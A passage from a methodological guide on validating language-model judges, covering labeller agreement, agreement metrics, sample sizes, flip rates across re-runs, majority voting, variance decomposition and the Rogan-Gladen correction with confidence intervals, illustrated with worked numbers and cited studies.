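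Before discussion, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was slightly lower, at 49%. Among labels given with "strong" confidence, it rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, but with about 60 to 70 comparisons on each side, that rise could be chance. Selecting the confident labels seems to have mattered at least as much as the discussion.

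The final benchmark also leaves out pairs that the labelling researcher scored less than two points apart on a five-point scale. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to have clear answers, but an evaluator measuring a judge's error rates on test data should keep the doubtful items, because the judge will grade those too. Without them, the error rates would cover only the easy part of the data.

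The reasons for disagreement also matter, because only some disagreements come from mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Better instructions or more time might fix those. Another 23% came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out, and 21% from different views on what makes a proposal valuable, which no amount of care would be likely to resolve.

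The report should also give each labeller's share of the labels. One researcher supplied 38 of TASTE's 92 reference labels and another supplied 27, so the benchmark depends heavily on two people's taste, although other researchers' scores served as a check. The labellers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and a commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong post doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

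### Items with no single right label

On some items, two competent people can give different labels and both be right. For example, a sarcastic reply may be insulting under one reasonable reading of a rubric and harmless under another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the result of checking a judge on such items depends on how the evaluator asks for ratings, combines ratings from several people, and measures agreement. The judge that common validation methods ranked best performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

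If labellers must pick one option, the record looks the same whether they were certain or chose at random. A better form lets them mark every label they would defend. Suppose labellers call 90 of 200 answers clearly correct and 90 clearly incorrect, and find both labels defensible for the other 20. The share of correct answers is 45% if all the ambiguous ones count as incorrect and 55% if they all count as correct. The evaluator can report this range, give the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the 180 clear answers, and list its verdicts on the other 20 separately. Labelling more answers of the same kind won't narrow the range. Only a more precise definition of "correct" could do that, and it would change the quantity being estimated.

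### Choosing a measure of agreement

The report should always include the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each reference label occurs with each judge verdict. Readers can calculate nearly every other measure from it, but they can't recover the counts from a single agreement figure. If the sample is stratified, the report needs both the raw and the weighted counts.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy as the main metric for comparing judges. It is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, but on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With more than two classes, it is the share of each class that the judge labels correctly, averaged across classes. Many papers instead report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

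Kappa shares the weakness of overall accuracy (raw agreement, in the table below): it changes with the share of correct answers even when the judge doesn't. The judge below always has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7:

| True share correct | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Correlation | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
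| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Between the second row and the last, raw agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.89 while kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.34. An evaluator who saw only one of these figures might conclude that the judge had improved on the new model or that it had broken down, depending on the figure. F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of acceptances that are correct, rises from 0.39 in the first row to 0.94 in the last.

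Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which someone picks one of three judges and uses it to rank five models. Picking by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so many were worse than any judge an evaluator would seriously consider, and the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller among real candidates.

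Balanced accuracy, like J, doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict, so a report needs to give sensitivity and specificity separately. Kappa is still useful for describing how well two human labellers agree, since neither is the standard for the other. It is also informative to compare the judge's kappa with a human to the humans' kappa with each other, as long as both are calculated on the same items. Correlation works for graded scores, but it ignores a constant offset between the judge's scores and the human's.

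### Comparing the judge with a human labeller

A judge that disagrees with human labellers 20% of the time may be no worse than another human labeller. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test of this. It sets aside one human labeller at a time and compares, item by item, how well that person and the judge match the remaining humans. If the person does at least as well as the judge on 85% of items, and the judge does at least as well as the person on 80% (ties count for both), the gap is 5 points. The evaluator chooses a margin, ε, to allow for the judge's lower cost, and tests whether the gap is significantly smaller than ε. If it is, the judge "wins" against that person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the labellers. The result depends on ε, so the report has to state it. With fewer than 30 items, the usual t-test may be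 invalid, and the evaluator should use an alternative such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

This procedure was designed for data in which the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a few human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's label. The judge passes if the labels agree not meaningfully less with its label included than when all of them are human. In trials with 18 models, five prompting techniques and 20 datasets, about 100 items were often enough, and the models passed in about half of the set-ups. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task, which is another reason not to assume that a judge that passes on one kind of data will pass on another.

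A judge can pass such a test and still give an inaccurate raw score. On a set where half the answers are correct, a human labeller with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 each would match the reference label 80% of the time, as often as the judge in the running example. The human's mistakes would cancel out and give the model a score of 0.50, while the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects and gives it 0.60. Passing the test can justify using the judge as one more labeller, but the evaluator still needs the judge's two error rates to interpret its score.

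Dev and colleagues compared judges with nonexperts, using expert grades as the reference. The nonexperts were three administrative assistants, who graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology, who graded the 48 BioTAQ answers. Error was measured as the average distance from the expert score, rescaled to be comparable across datasets. The plain single-rubric prompt cut this error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline judges, such as the specialised open model Prometheus. The best version matched a small group of nonexperts and sometimes beat them, and it took less than a thousandth of the time and money.

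With so few graders and items, a tie is weak evidence that the judge and the nonexpert are equally good. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so current ones may do better. A more serious limit for this topic is that all 48 biology answers came from one weak model, Mistral 7B, so the result can't show how the same judge would handle a stronger model's mistakes.

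If a judge matches experts as closely as nonexperts do, nonexpert labels are a poor standard for checking it, because some of its apparent errors would be cases where the judge was right and the nonexpert was wrong.

### How many labels are enough

Sensitivity depends only on the correct answers in the sample and specificity only on the incorrect ones, so the total number of labels can be misleading. For a rate s measured on n independent answers, the 95% interval is roughly s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). For the judge in the running example, this gives:

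| Labelled answers in each class | Sensitivity of 0.9 | Specificity of 0.7 | Youden's J of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.12 | ±0.18 | ±0.21 |
| 50 | ±0.08 | ±0.13 | ±0.15 |
| 100 | ±0.06 | ±0.09 | ±0.11 |
| 200 | ±0.04 | ±0.06 | ±0.08 |
| 400 | ±0.03 | ±0.04 | ±0.05 |

With 50 incorrect answers, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83. A raw score of 0.60 would then fit a true rate anywhere from 36% to 59%, even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity exactly. Halving an interval takes four times as many labels. The formula is also unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If a judge makes no mistakes on 30 incorrect answers, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the judge's error rate on such answers could still be almost 10%.

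Measuring specificity takes more labels when the model is strong, because only incorrect answers count toward it. If the new model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers will contain about 20 incorrect ones, and the interval on specificity will be ±0.20. Getting 100 incorrect answers would take about 1,000 labels.

Oversampling the answers that the judge rejected yields more wrong answers, but it can still leave the estimate of specificity imprecise. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, the judge might reject 160 answers, of which 70 are wrong, and accept 840, of which 30 are wrong. Labelling all 160 rejected answers and a random 40 of the accepted ones would yield about 71 wrong answers, compared with about 20 in a random sample of 200. But specificity also depends on how many wrong answers the judge accepted, and the sample would contain only one or two of those,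 each representing 21 accepted answers. Oversampling questions that the model is likely to get wrong is safer, because it adds both wrong answers that the judge rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. How to divide a labelling budget between correct and incorrect answers also depends on the correction that the evaluator plans to use.

An evaluator who wants to know whether the judge treats the models alike needs human labels for each model's answers. Fiedler's figures show how imprecise such comparisons can be. On the biology questions, the 95% interval for Mistral Large's J ran from 0.28 to 0.49 on Qwen's answers and from −0.06 to 0.25 on Gemma's, so the judge may have been no better than chance on Gemma's answers. The difference between the two was still large enough to detect. On mathematics, the interval for the difference ran from 0.25 in Qwen's favour to 0.02 in Gemma's, which is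 consistent with either no gap or a serious one.

The number of items can also overstate the amount of evidence. TASTE's 92 pairs aren't independent, because they come from only 50 proposals and one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. A model that misjudges one proposal may therefore lose several pairs at once. The interval around Claude Fable 5's 60% would be about ±10 points if the pairs were independent, but ±14 points if they carried only as much information as 46 independent pairs.

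The human figure of 77% is also uncertain. It rests on 85 pairs, since the other seven produced ties. In many pairs, no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so the team combined scores from different people. When Baig and colleagues randomly chose which pairs to remove to enforce the limit of ten, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. People probably do better than Fable 5 on this task, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the 17-point difference between the headline figures makes it appear.

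Results on small subsets need even more care. When the team hid the question that had prompted the proposals, models improved by 17 points on pairs that answered the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs per model.

Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found two newer models near chance and one below it. On 92 independent pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's score is at the top of that range, and a score a few points under 50% would not be evidence that a model judges worse than chance. The rerun gives no reason to expect newer models to be better judges of research proposals, but ranking models within that range would require many more pairs from many more proposals.

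## Running the judge more than once

Running the judge several times on the same input shows how often its verdict changes, but measuring how often it is wrong requires human labels. Re-runs cost little and don't need those labels, so an evaluator can do them on the test data straight away.

### Changing one thing at a time

To measure the judge's own randomness, the evaluator generates the answers once, saves them, and grades each one R times with the same model, prompt, rubric and settings. Other factors come afterwards, one at a time, with several re-runs under each condition:

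| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answers, prompt, order, judge model | Chance variation in the verdicts |
| Order of the two answers | Answers, prompt, judge model | Preference for the first or second position |
| Wording of the prompt | Answers, order, judge model, meaning of the rubric | Sensitivity to wording |
| Judge model | Answers, prompt, order | Dependence on the choice of judge |

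The re-runs within each condition matter because random variation can be mistaken for a systematic effect, and vice versa. Suppose a judge always prefers the answer that comes first. With a fixed order, it gives the same verdict on every run, and swapping the order reverses every verdict. If the software shuffles the order on each call, the same judge's verdicts seem random.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to share the same rubric, answer format and scoring mode, since otherwise they may measure different things. It also distinguishes factors whose effects an evaluator can average out from factors that need separate reporting. Averaging over re-runs, or over a sample of equivalent wordings, reduces the random part of the error. But re-running one judge model doesn't show how another would have scored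 the data, so the evaluator should report the scores from different judge models side by side.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark, 23 times with the same agent and set-up. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. In each run, the agent took different steps, a language model wrote new grading criteria for each task, and the judge applied those criteria with some randomness. Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that the 23 scores therefore can't show how much of the variation came from the judge alone.

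The spread is also wider than expected if tasks succeed or fail independently. If each task had a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. For real tasks it should be smaller, because an agent solves some of them nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. Something may therefore have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a brief tool outage, although 23 runs are too few to be sure.

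An evaluator can separate the three sources of variation by adding them one at a time. Regrading one saved set of agent runs with one saved set of criteria measures the judge's variation. Writing new criteria before each regrading adds the variation from the criteria, and also rerunning the agents each time adds the variation from the agents. Suppose the standard deviations at these three stages were 1, 3 and 5.4 points. The evaluator would square them to get variances, which can be added and subtracted, of 1, 9 and about 29. Subtracting each variance from the next shows that the judge would account for 1 of the 29, the criteria for 8 and the agents for 20.

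### Measures of instability

An item's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the judge gives different verdicts. Ten runs on one item make 45 pairs. If the judge accepts the answer nine times and rejects it once, 9 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 20%. If it accepts five times and rejects five times, 25 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 56%. The judge's flip rate is the average over all items.

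*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) splits this average into two parts. The waver fraction is the share of items on which the judge changed its verdict at least once, and the conditional intensity is the average flip rate on those items. Suppose a judge grades four answers ten times each and accepts them 10, 10, 9 and 5 times. It changed its verdict on two of the four, so the waver fraction is 50%. The flip rates on those two are 20% and 56%, so the conditional intensity is their average, 38%. Multiplying the two parts gives an overall flip rate of 19%.

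The waver fraction grows with the number of re-runs. An item on which the judge gives its less common verdict 5% of the time has a 10% chance of showing a change in two runs and a 40% chance in ten. Waver fractions are therefore comparable only at the same R. The flip rate is, on average, the same for any R.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of runs that go against the judge's most common verdict. For a judge that gives one verdict 86% of the time and the other 14%, this share is 14%. The rate over pairs, which is how often a second run would contradict the first, is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%, because either run can be the one that gives the rare verdict.

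A minority share averaged over many items doesn't correspond to a single pairwise flip rate. The 13.6% average that Yagubyan reports could mean a pairwise flip rate anywhere from about 14% to 24%. The rate would be about 14% if all the disagreement fell on items whose verdicts split in half, and near 24% if the disagreement were spread evenly across all items. A report that gives a flip rate has to say which definition it uses.

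For ratings, such as scores from 1 to 10, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in individual scores that comes from differences between items rather than between re-runs of the same item. It is 1 if re-runs always agree.

The intraclass correlation depends on the items as well as the judge. Yagubyan found values of 0.58 and 0.77 for two judges, but had chosen pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Scores for the same answer varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the judges were just as noisy on answers whose quality varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the intraclass correlation would be 2² / (2² + 0.6²), or 0.92. A high value on development data with good and bad answers can therefore drop on test data where all the answers are good, even if the judge's noise stays the same.

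### How often judges contradict themselves

Ayyagari had four judges grade saved answers from ten models, ten times each. The temperature was zero, which is meant to make a model always pick its most likely next word, though commercial services still return varying output. The judges compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). For the two Sonnet judges, the waver fractions below are the flip rate divided by the conditional intensity.

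| Judge | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Waver fraction, Arena-Hard | Conditional intensity, Arena-Hard | Neighbouring Arena-Hard ranks unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24% | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34% | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not completed | 3.57% | 9.0% | 40% | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.29% | 4.94% | 12.5% | 40% | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.71% | 5.16% | 13.7% | 38% | 6 of 9 |

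Flip rates ran from 0.13% to 9.7%, mainly because the judges differed in how many items they gave inconsistent verdicts on. On those items, two runs of the same judge disagreed about two times in five, and this rate (the conditional intensity) hardly varied between judges. Haiku's lead may be partly artificial, because Ayyagari didn't prevent the provider from returning stored verdicts, which never flip.

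On the third benchmark, MT-Bench, the judge gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. Re-running the judge changed which of two models scored higher on a question, or whether they tied, in 0.7% to 14.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

Most of this noise averaged out in the rankings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the principal judge, the sets of the top one, top three and top five models were identical in all ten re-runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Only nearly tied models changed places, such as two Llama models with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, which swapped in four of the ten re-runs. But Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of re-runs. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, since even Haiku's top five differed in more than a third of pairs. Two models were almost tied for fifth place, and a handful of flips could swap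 them.

Ayyagari also tested whether a standard leaderboard, with one run per prompt, can separate models in neighbouring ranks. Ayyagari resampled the prompts 20,000 times, drew one run for each, and counted a pair as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in less than 95% of the resamples. With Gemini as judge, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were unresolved. Removing the judge's randomness from the calculation still left 6. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, the judge's randomness added one unresolved pair in one case and none in the others. The main obstacle was that 500 prompts are too few to separate similar models. Haiku's verdicts almost never contradicted each other, yet it left more pairs unresolved than Gemini did.

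Yagubyan used fewer items and many more re-runs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a task's verdicts went against the majority, but the two judges' medians were only 4% and 6%. Each judge had 8 tasks where this share was above 20%, and on roughly a third of the tasks the verdict never changed. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

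These rates probably overstate the problem for current judges. Both models are old and small, the main trials used a temperature of 1, and the pairs were deliberately close. The software also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so a preference for one position would count as a flip. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested were steadier, as were Ayyagari's judges. Yagubyan's data are more useful for showing how unevenly instability is spread across items and how many votes it takes to settle the difficult ones.

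Judges can be almost perfectly stable on narrow yes-or-no questions. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four judges check 320 texts against a rubric, with 90 runs for each text. On average, more than 99% of the verdicts matched. The stated reasons were much less consistent. When asked whether a text stayed within 200 words, the judges nearly always repeated their verdict, but the word count they cited most often appeared in only about 19% of runs, so they evidently weren't counting. A flip rate near zero is therefore no evidence that a verdict is correct, and ordinary code is better for counting words.

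### Why re-runs barely narrow the interval

Let pᵢ be the probability that the judge accepts item i on any one call. Re-runs of that item vary around pᵢ with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Write W for the average of this within-item variance, and B for the between-item variance, which is how much pᵢ itself differs from item to item. Averaging R re-runs divides W by R but has no effect on B. Averaging over n independent items divides both by n, so

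variance of the mean score = (B + W/R) / n.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives the one-run version for models that answer sampled questions, and the same algebra works for a judge that grades sampled answers.

The flip rate supplies W. Two runs on item i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so W is half the flip rate. Take Gemini's 4.94% on Arena-Hard, which makes W 0.0247. If the judge accepts half the answers, a single verdict has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.2253 for B. With 500 items, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is:

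| Re-runs per item | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.0224 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0218 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 0.0215 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.0213 |
| No limit | – | 0.0212 |

Judging each of the 500 items ten times instead of once makes the interval only 5% narrower. Grading 49 new items once each would reduce the standard error as much as those 4,500 extra calls. The real gain on Arena-Hard is probably smaller still, because Ayyagari counts a change from a win to a tie as a flip, even though it moves the score only half as far as a change from a win to a loss.

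With unlimited re-runs, the standard error falls to its one-run value times the square root of the intraclass correlation. The correlation here is 0.2253/0.25, or 0.90, and its square root is 0.95, so re-running can cut the standard error by at most about 5%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated attempts by models that write code. These figures are for graded models, not judges, but they show the range. At 0.59, unlimited re-runs would cut the standard error by 23%, and at 0.95 by less than 3%.

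### When re-runs are worth the money

Re-runs help more when comparing two similar models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same split of the variance to the difference between two models' scores. A question that is hard for both models lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference, but the judge's randomness doesn't cancel. Suppose single-run verdicts on two equally good models differ on 10% of 500 questions, and the flip rate is 4.94% for each model's answers. Ten re-runs then cut the standard error of the difference by about a quarter, from 0.0141 to 0.0105.

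Re-runs also help when the claim covers only a specific set of items, such as 20 answers that led to complaints. The items are then not a sample, so B drops out and only W/(Rn) remains. With the same W, one run on 20 answers has a standard error of 0.035, and ten runs reduce it to 0.011. On 500 fixed items, a single run already has a standard error of 0.007. If the 20 answers are instead a sample from a larger population, re-runs narrow the interval by the same 5% as before, and the evaluator needs more answers.

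Decisions about single items are the clearest case, for example when a judge decides whether a product may send a reply. Here the evaluator can take a majority vote. If runs are independent, the chance that the vote gives the judge's more common verdict depends on how one-sided the judge is on that item:

| Share of runs with the more common verdict | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
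| 95% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 86% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Most items need few repeat votes or none, and the closest ones need more than anyone is likely to run. Yagubyan's results fit this pattern. Averaged over the 29 tasks, one trial matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and it took 3 trials to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

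An evaluator can save judge calls by running every item a few times and adding votes only where the runs disagree. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 trials for this first screening. With only three, an item on which the judge's verdicts split 86 to 14 would look unanimous 64% of the time. This does little harm if the evaluator only wants the judge's most common verdict, because the unanimous verdict is almost always that one. But three matching runs don't show that the judge would give the same verdict every time.

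A majority vote recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If the judge accepts a particular wrong answer on 70% of calls, a majority vote of eleven calls accepts it 92% of the time. The effect on the judge's overall error rates depends on how consistently it repeats its mistakes. In the running example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If each wrong answer had a 30% chance of acceptance on every call, eleven votes would raise specificity from 0.70 to 0.92. If the judge always accepted the same 30% of wrong answers and always rejected the rest, voting would change nothing. Yang and colleagues' small Qwen3 judge, which gained little from voting, was close to the second case.

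Error rates measured on single verdicts don't apply to majority votes. An evaluator who takes the majority of R verdicts on each test item has to do the same on the calibration set. The plain average of R verdicts avoids this problem, because it has the same expected error rates as a single run.

### Stability can fall on new data

Judges change their verdicts mostly on close calls, so a flip rate from the development data is a poor guide to the rate on test data with more of them. Yagubyan's 14 most stable tasks had an average minority share of 2.9%, and the other 15 had 23.6%. With the same judge and settings, the overall share would be 5% if one item in ten were of the unstable kind and 13% if half were. The gap between the two groups is somewhat exaggerated because Yagubyan sorted the tasks by minority share.

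Ayyagari's results contain a more direct example. In the main study, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard when it compared ten recent models with a version of GPT-4 from 2023. In a pilot on 80 of the prompts, it compared two models from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and flipped 2.9%, about 22 times as often. The pilot also took verdicts from free text, while the main study used a fixed format, so the closeness of the answers may not explain the whole difference. With the same ten models, Sonnet 4.5 also flipped nearly twice as often on AlpacaEval 2 as on Arena-Hard.

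This matters most to evaluators who check a judge on clearly good or clearly bad answers and then use it to compare two strong models. The remedy is to measure the flip rate again on the test data. Two runs over many items measure it better than many runs over a few, because instability varies widely from item to item. In the running example, where the flip rate is near 5%, a second run over all 1,000 answers would measure it to within about 1.4 percentage points.

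### Order, wording and the choice of judge

Other factors in the design often matter more than random variation between runs. In Ayyagari's pilot, swapping the order of the two Gemini models' answers didn't change the winner, and Haiku's flip rate was almost the same in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%). But one of the two models was clearly stronger, which could hide a preference for one position. The main study always showed the reference answer first, so any such preference would have biased the win rates, and re-runs wouldn't have revealed it.

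Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured response A on 21 of 29 tasks, and interprets this as a preference for the answer shown first. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every response A, so it may have preferred its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Recording the answers' order and author for each call, and analysing them as separate factors, would have distinguished the two explanations.

To test the effect of wording, Yagubyan compared two equivalent prompts on 10 tasks with both judges, using 20 trials per prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of task and judge. Some of those tasks were borderline under the first prompt, so chance alone could have changed a few majorities. Weng and colleagues subtract the changes seen between runs of the original prompt, which gives a fairer figure for the effect of wording.

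Replacing the judge usually changes scores more than re-running it. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini score 200 items per task ten times each at temperature zero. Scores for the same item had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When three different judges scored the same items, the standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.22, or 5 to 17 times the variance. The differences between judges were also consistent, and GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest of the three scores for faithfulness to the source on 90% of the items that Dalerci and colleagues examined for strong disagreement.

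*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found an even larger effect when models from seven providers scored the same texts. Averaged over the qualities scored, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from the models. Sentiment was an exception at 74%, perhaps because it leaves less room for interpretation.

Rankings are affected too. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings expected from the models' size, generation or public standing. Twelve of them held in all ten of Gemini's re-runs, but only eight held in every re-run of every judge that graded them. Some of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off at a length limit, and the judges may have treated these differently. Even so, re-running only Gemini would have made four of the orderings look more secure than they are.

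### A model that separates graders, items and models

An evaluator who varies several factors needs a way to estimate their effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose one. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Their method is a regression in which each score depends on a sum of effects:

underlying score = baseline + grader + graded model + item + grader-by-item

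The grader effect measures how lenient or strict a human or judge is on average. The model effect measures how good the graded model's answers are after allowing for who graded them, and the item effect measures how easy the question is. The grader-by-item effect captures when a grader is unusually lenient or strict on one question. For ratings from 1 to 10, the regression estimates nine cut-off points that divide the underlying score into the ten ratings, so it doesn't assume that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes other versions for pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes.

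The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values for each effect, updates it with the data, and returns a range with a stated probability of containing the effect. If there are many graders, the regression can treat humans and language models as two groups. It then pulls the estimate for a grader with few scores toward the average of its group, which keeps a few unusual scores from making that grader look extreme.

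To check whether a judge treats a new model differently from an old one, the evaluator adds a grader-by-model effect. Dubois and colleagues use it to test whether judges favour answers from their own model family. This effect matters more than the plain grader effect when comparing models, because a judge that is equally harsh on all of them leaves their ranking mostly unchanged. Estimating it requires human scores for answers from both models.

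The regression can also show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below zero. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency and recalculated, agreement rose substantially. The judges had mostly been stricter than the humans by a constant amount, which an evaluator can correct. If random noise had caused the disagreement, removing the averages would have changed little. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how real judges behave.

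For right-or-wrong verdicts, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out in the average grader effect. The judge in the running example accepted 120 of the 200 calibration answers and the humans accepted 100. The grader effect reflects only the net difference of 20, although the judge got 40 answers wrong. An evaluator who needs sensitivity and specificity should therefore model the judge's verdict separately for answers that humans called correct and answers they called incorrect.

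The regression also needs re-runs to separate a judge's consistent disagreements over particular answers from random ones. When each grader scores each answer only once, the two look identical. Grading even part of the data twice helps, because the judge will repeat consistent disagreements but often reverse random ones.

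## Correcting the score and putting an interval on it

Once an evaluator has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can undo the average effect of its errors. In terms of Youden's J, the judged rate is p = (1 − specificity) + θ × J. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. In the running example, the judge marks 60% of the new model's answers correct. The corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, which is the true rate. Adding 0.70 and subtracting 1 removes the 30 percentage points that this judge would give to a model that is always wrong. Dividing by J then rescales the result so that a model that is always right would score 100%.

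The formula can produce impossible values. If the judge had accepted only 25% of the answers, the result would be −0.08, which the evaluator would report as 0. Chance can explain a result slightly below 0, because the specificity was estimated from only 100 incorrect answers and is known to within about 9 points. A raw score of 0.15 would be harder to attribute to chance. A judge with a specificity near 0.70 should accept about 30% of answers even if all of them are wrong, so a score that low would suggest that the specificity has changed.

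### How wide the interval should be

A corrected score has sampling error from both datasets. A different 1,000 test answers would give a slightly different judged rate, and a different 200 calibration items would give slightly different error rates. Lee and colleagues combine the two in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

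Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. The running example gives these values:

| Source of error | Term in the sum | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate, from 1,000 test answers | 0.000240 | 24% |
| Specificity, from 100 incorrect answers | 0.000525 | 53% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct answers | 0.000225 | 23% |

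The terms add up to 0.00099. Dividing by J² (0.36) gives a variance of 0.00275 and a standard error of 0.052, so the 95% interval is 0.50 ± 0.10. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval of 0.60 ± 0.03 around the raw score, which is much narrower and misses the true rate.

Because three-quarters of the variance comes from the human labels, grading more test answers hardly helps. Even an unlimited number of them would narrow the interval only to ±0.09, while doubling the calibration set would narrow it to ±0.08.

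Dividing by J² makes weak judges very costly. The next table keeps the same sample sizes and a true rate of 50%, but gives the judge equal sensitivity and specificity:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Youden's J | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±0.11 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | ±0.24 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | ±0.76 |

The last interval covers every possible score. Fiedler also got a corrected interval from 0 to 1 on real data, for Gemma's accuracy in biology, where Mistral Large judged the answers with a J of only 0.09.

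The variance formula is an approximation that works poorly in small samples. Lee and colleagues therefore add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before applying the formula, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the running example, the interval changes little, becoming 0.39 to 0.60.

### Testing the correction

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates and sample sizes as the running example. They tried 21 true rates between 0 and 1 and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. For the corrected score, coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate, was close to 95% at every rate tried. For the raw score, it was almost zero except at a few true rates, where the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel.

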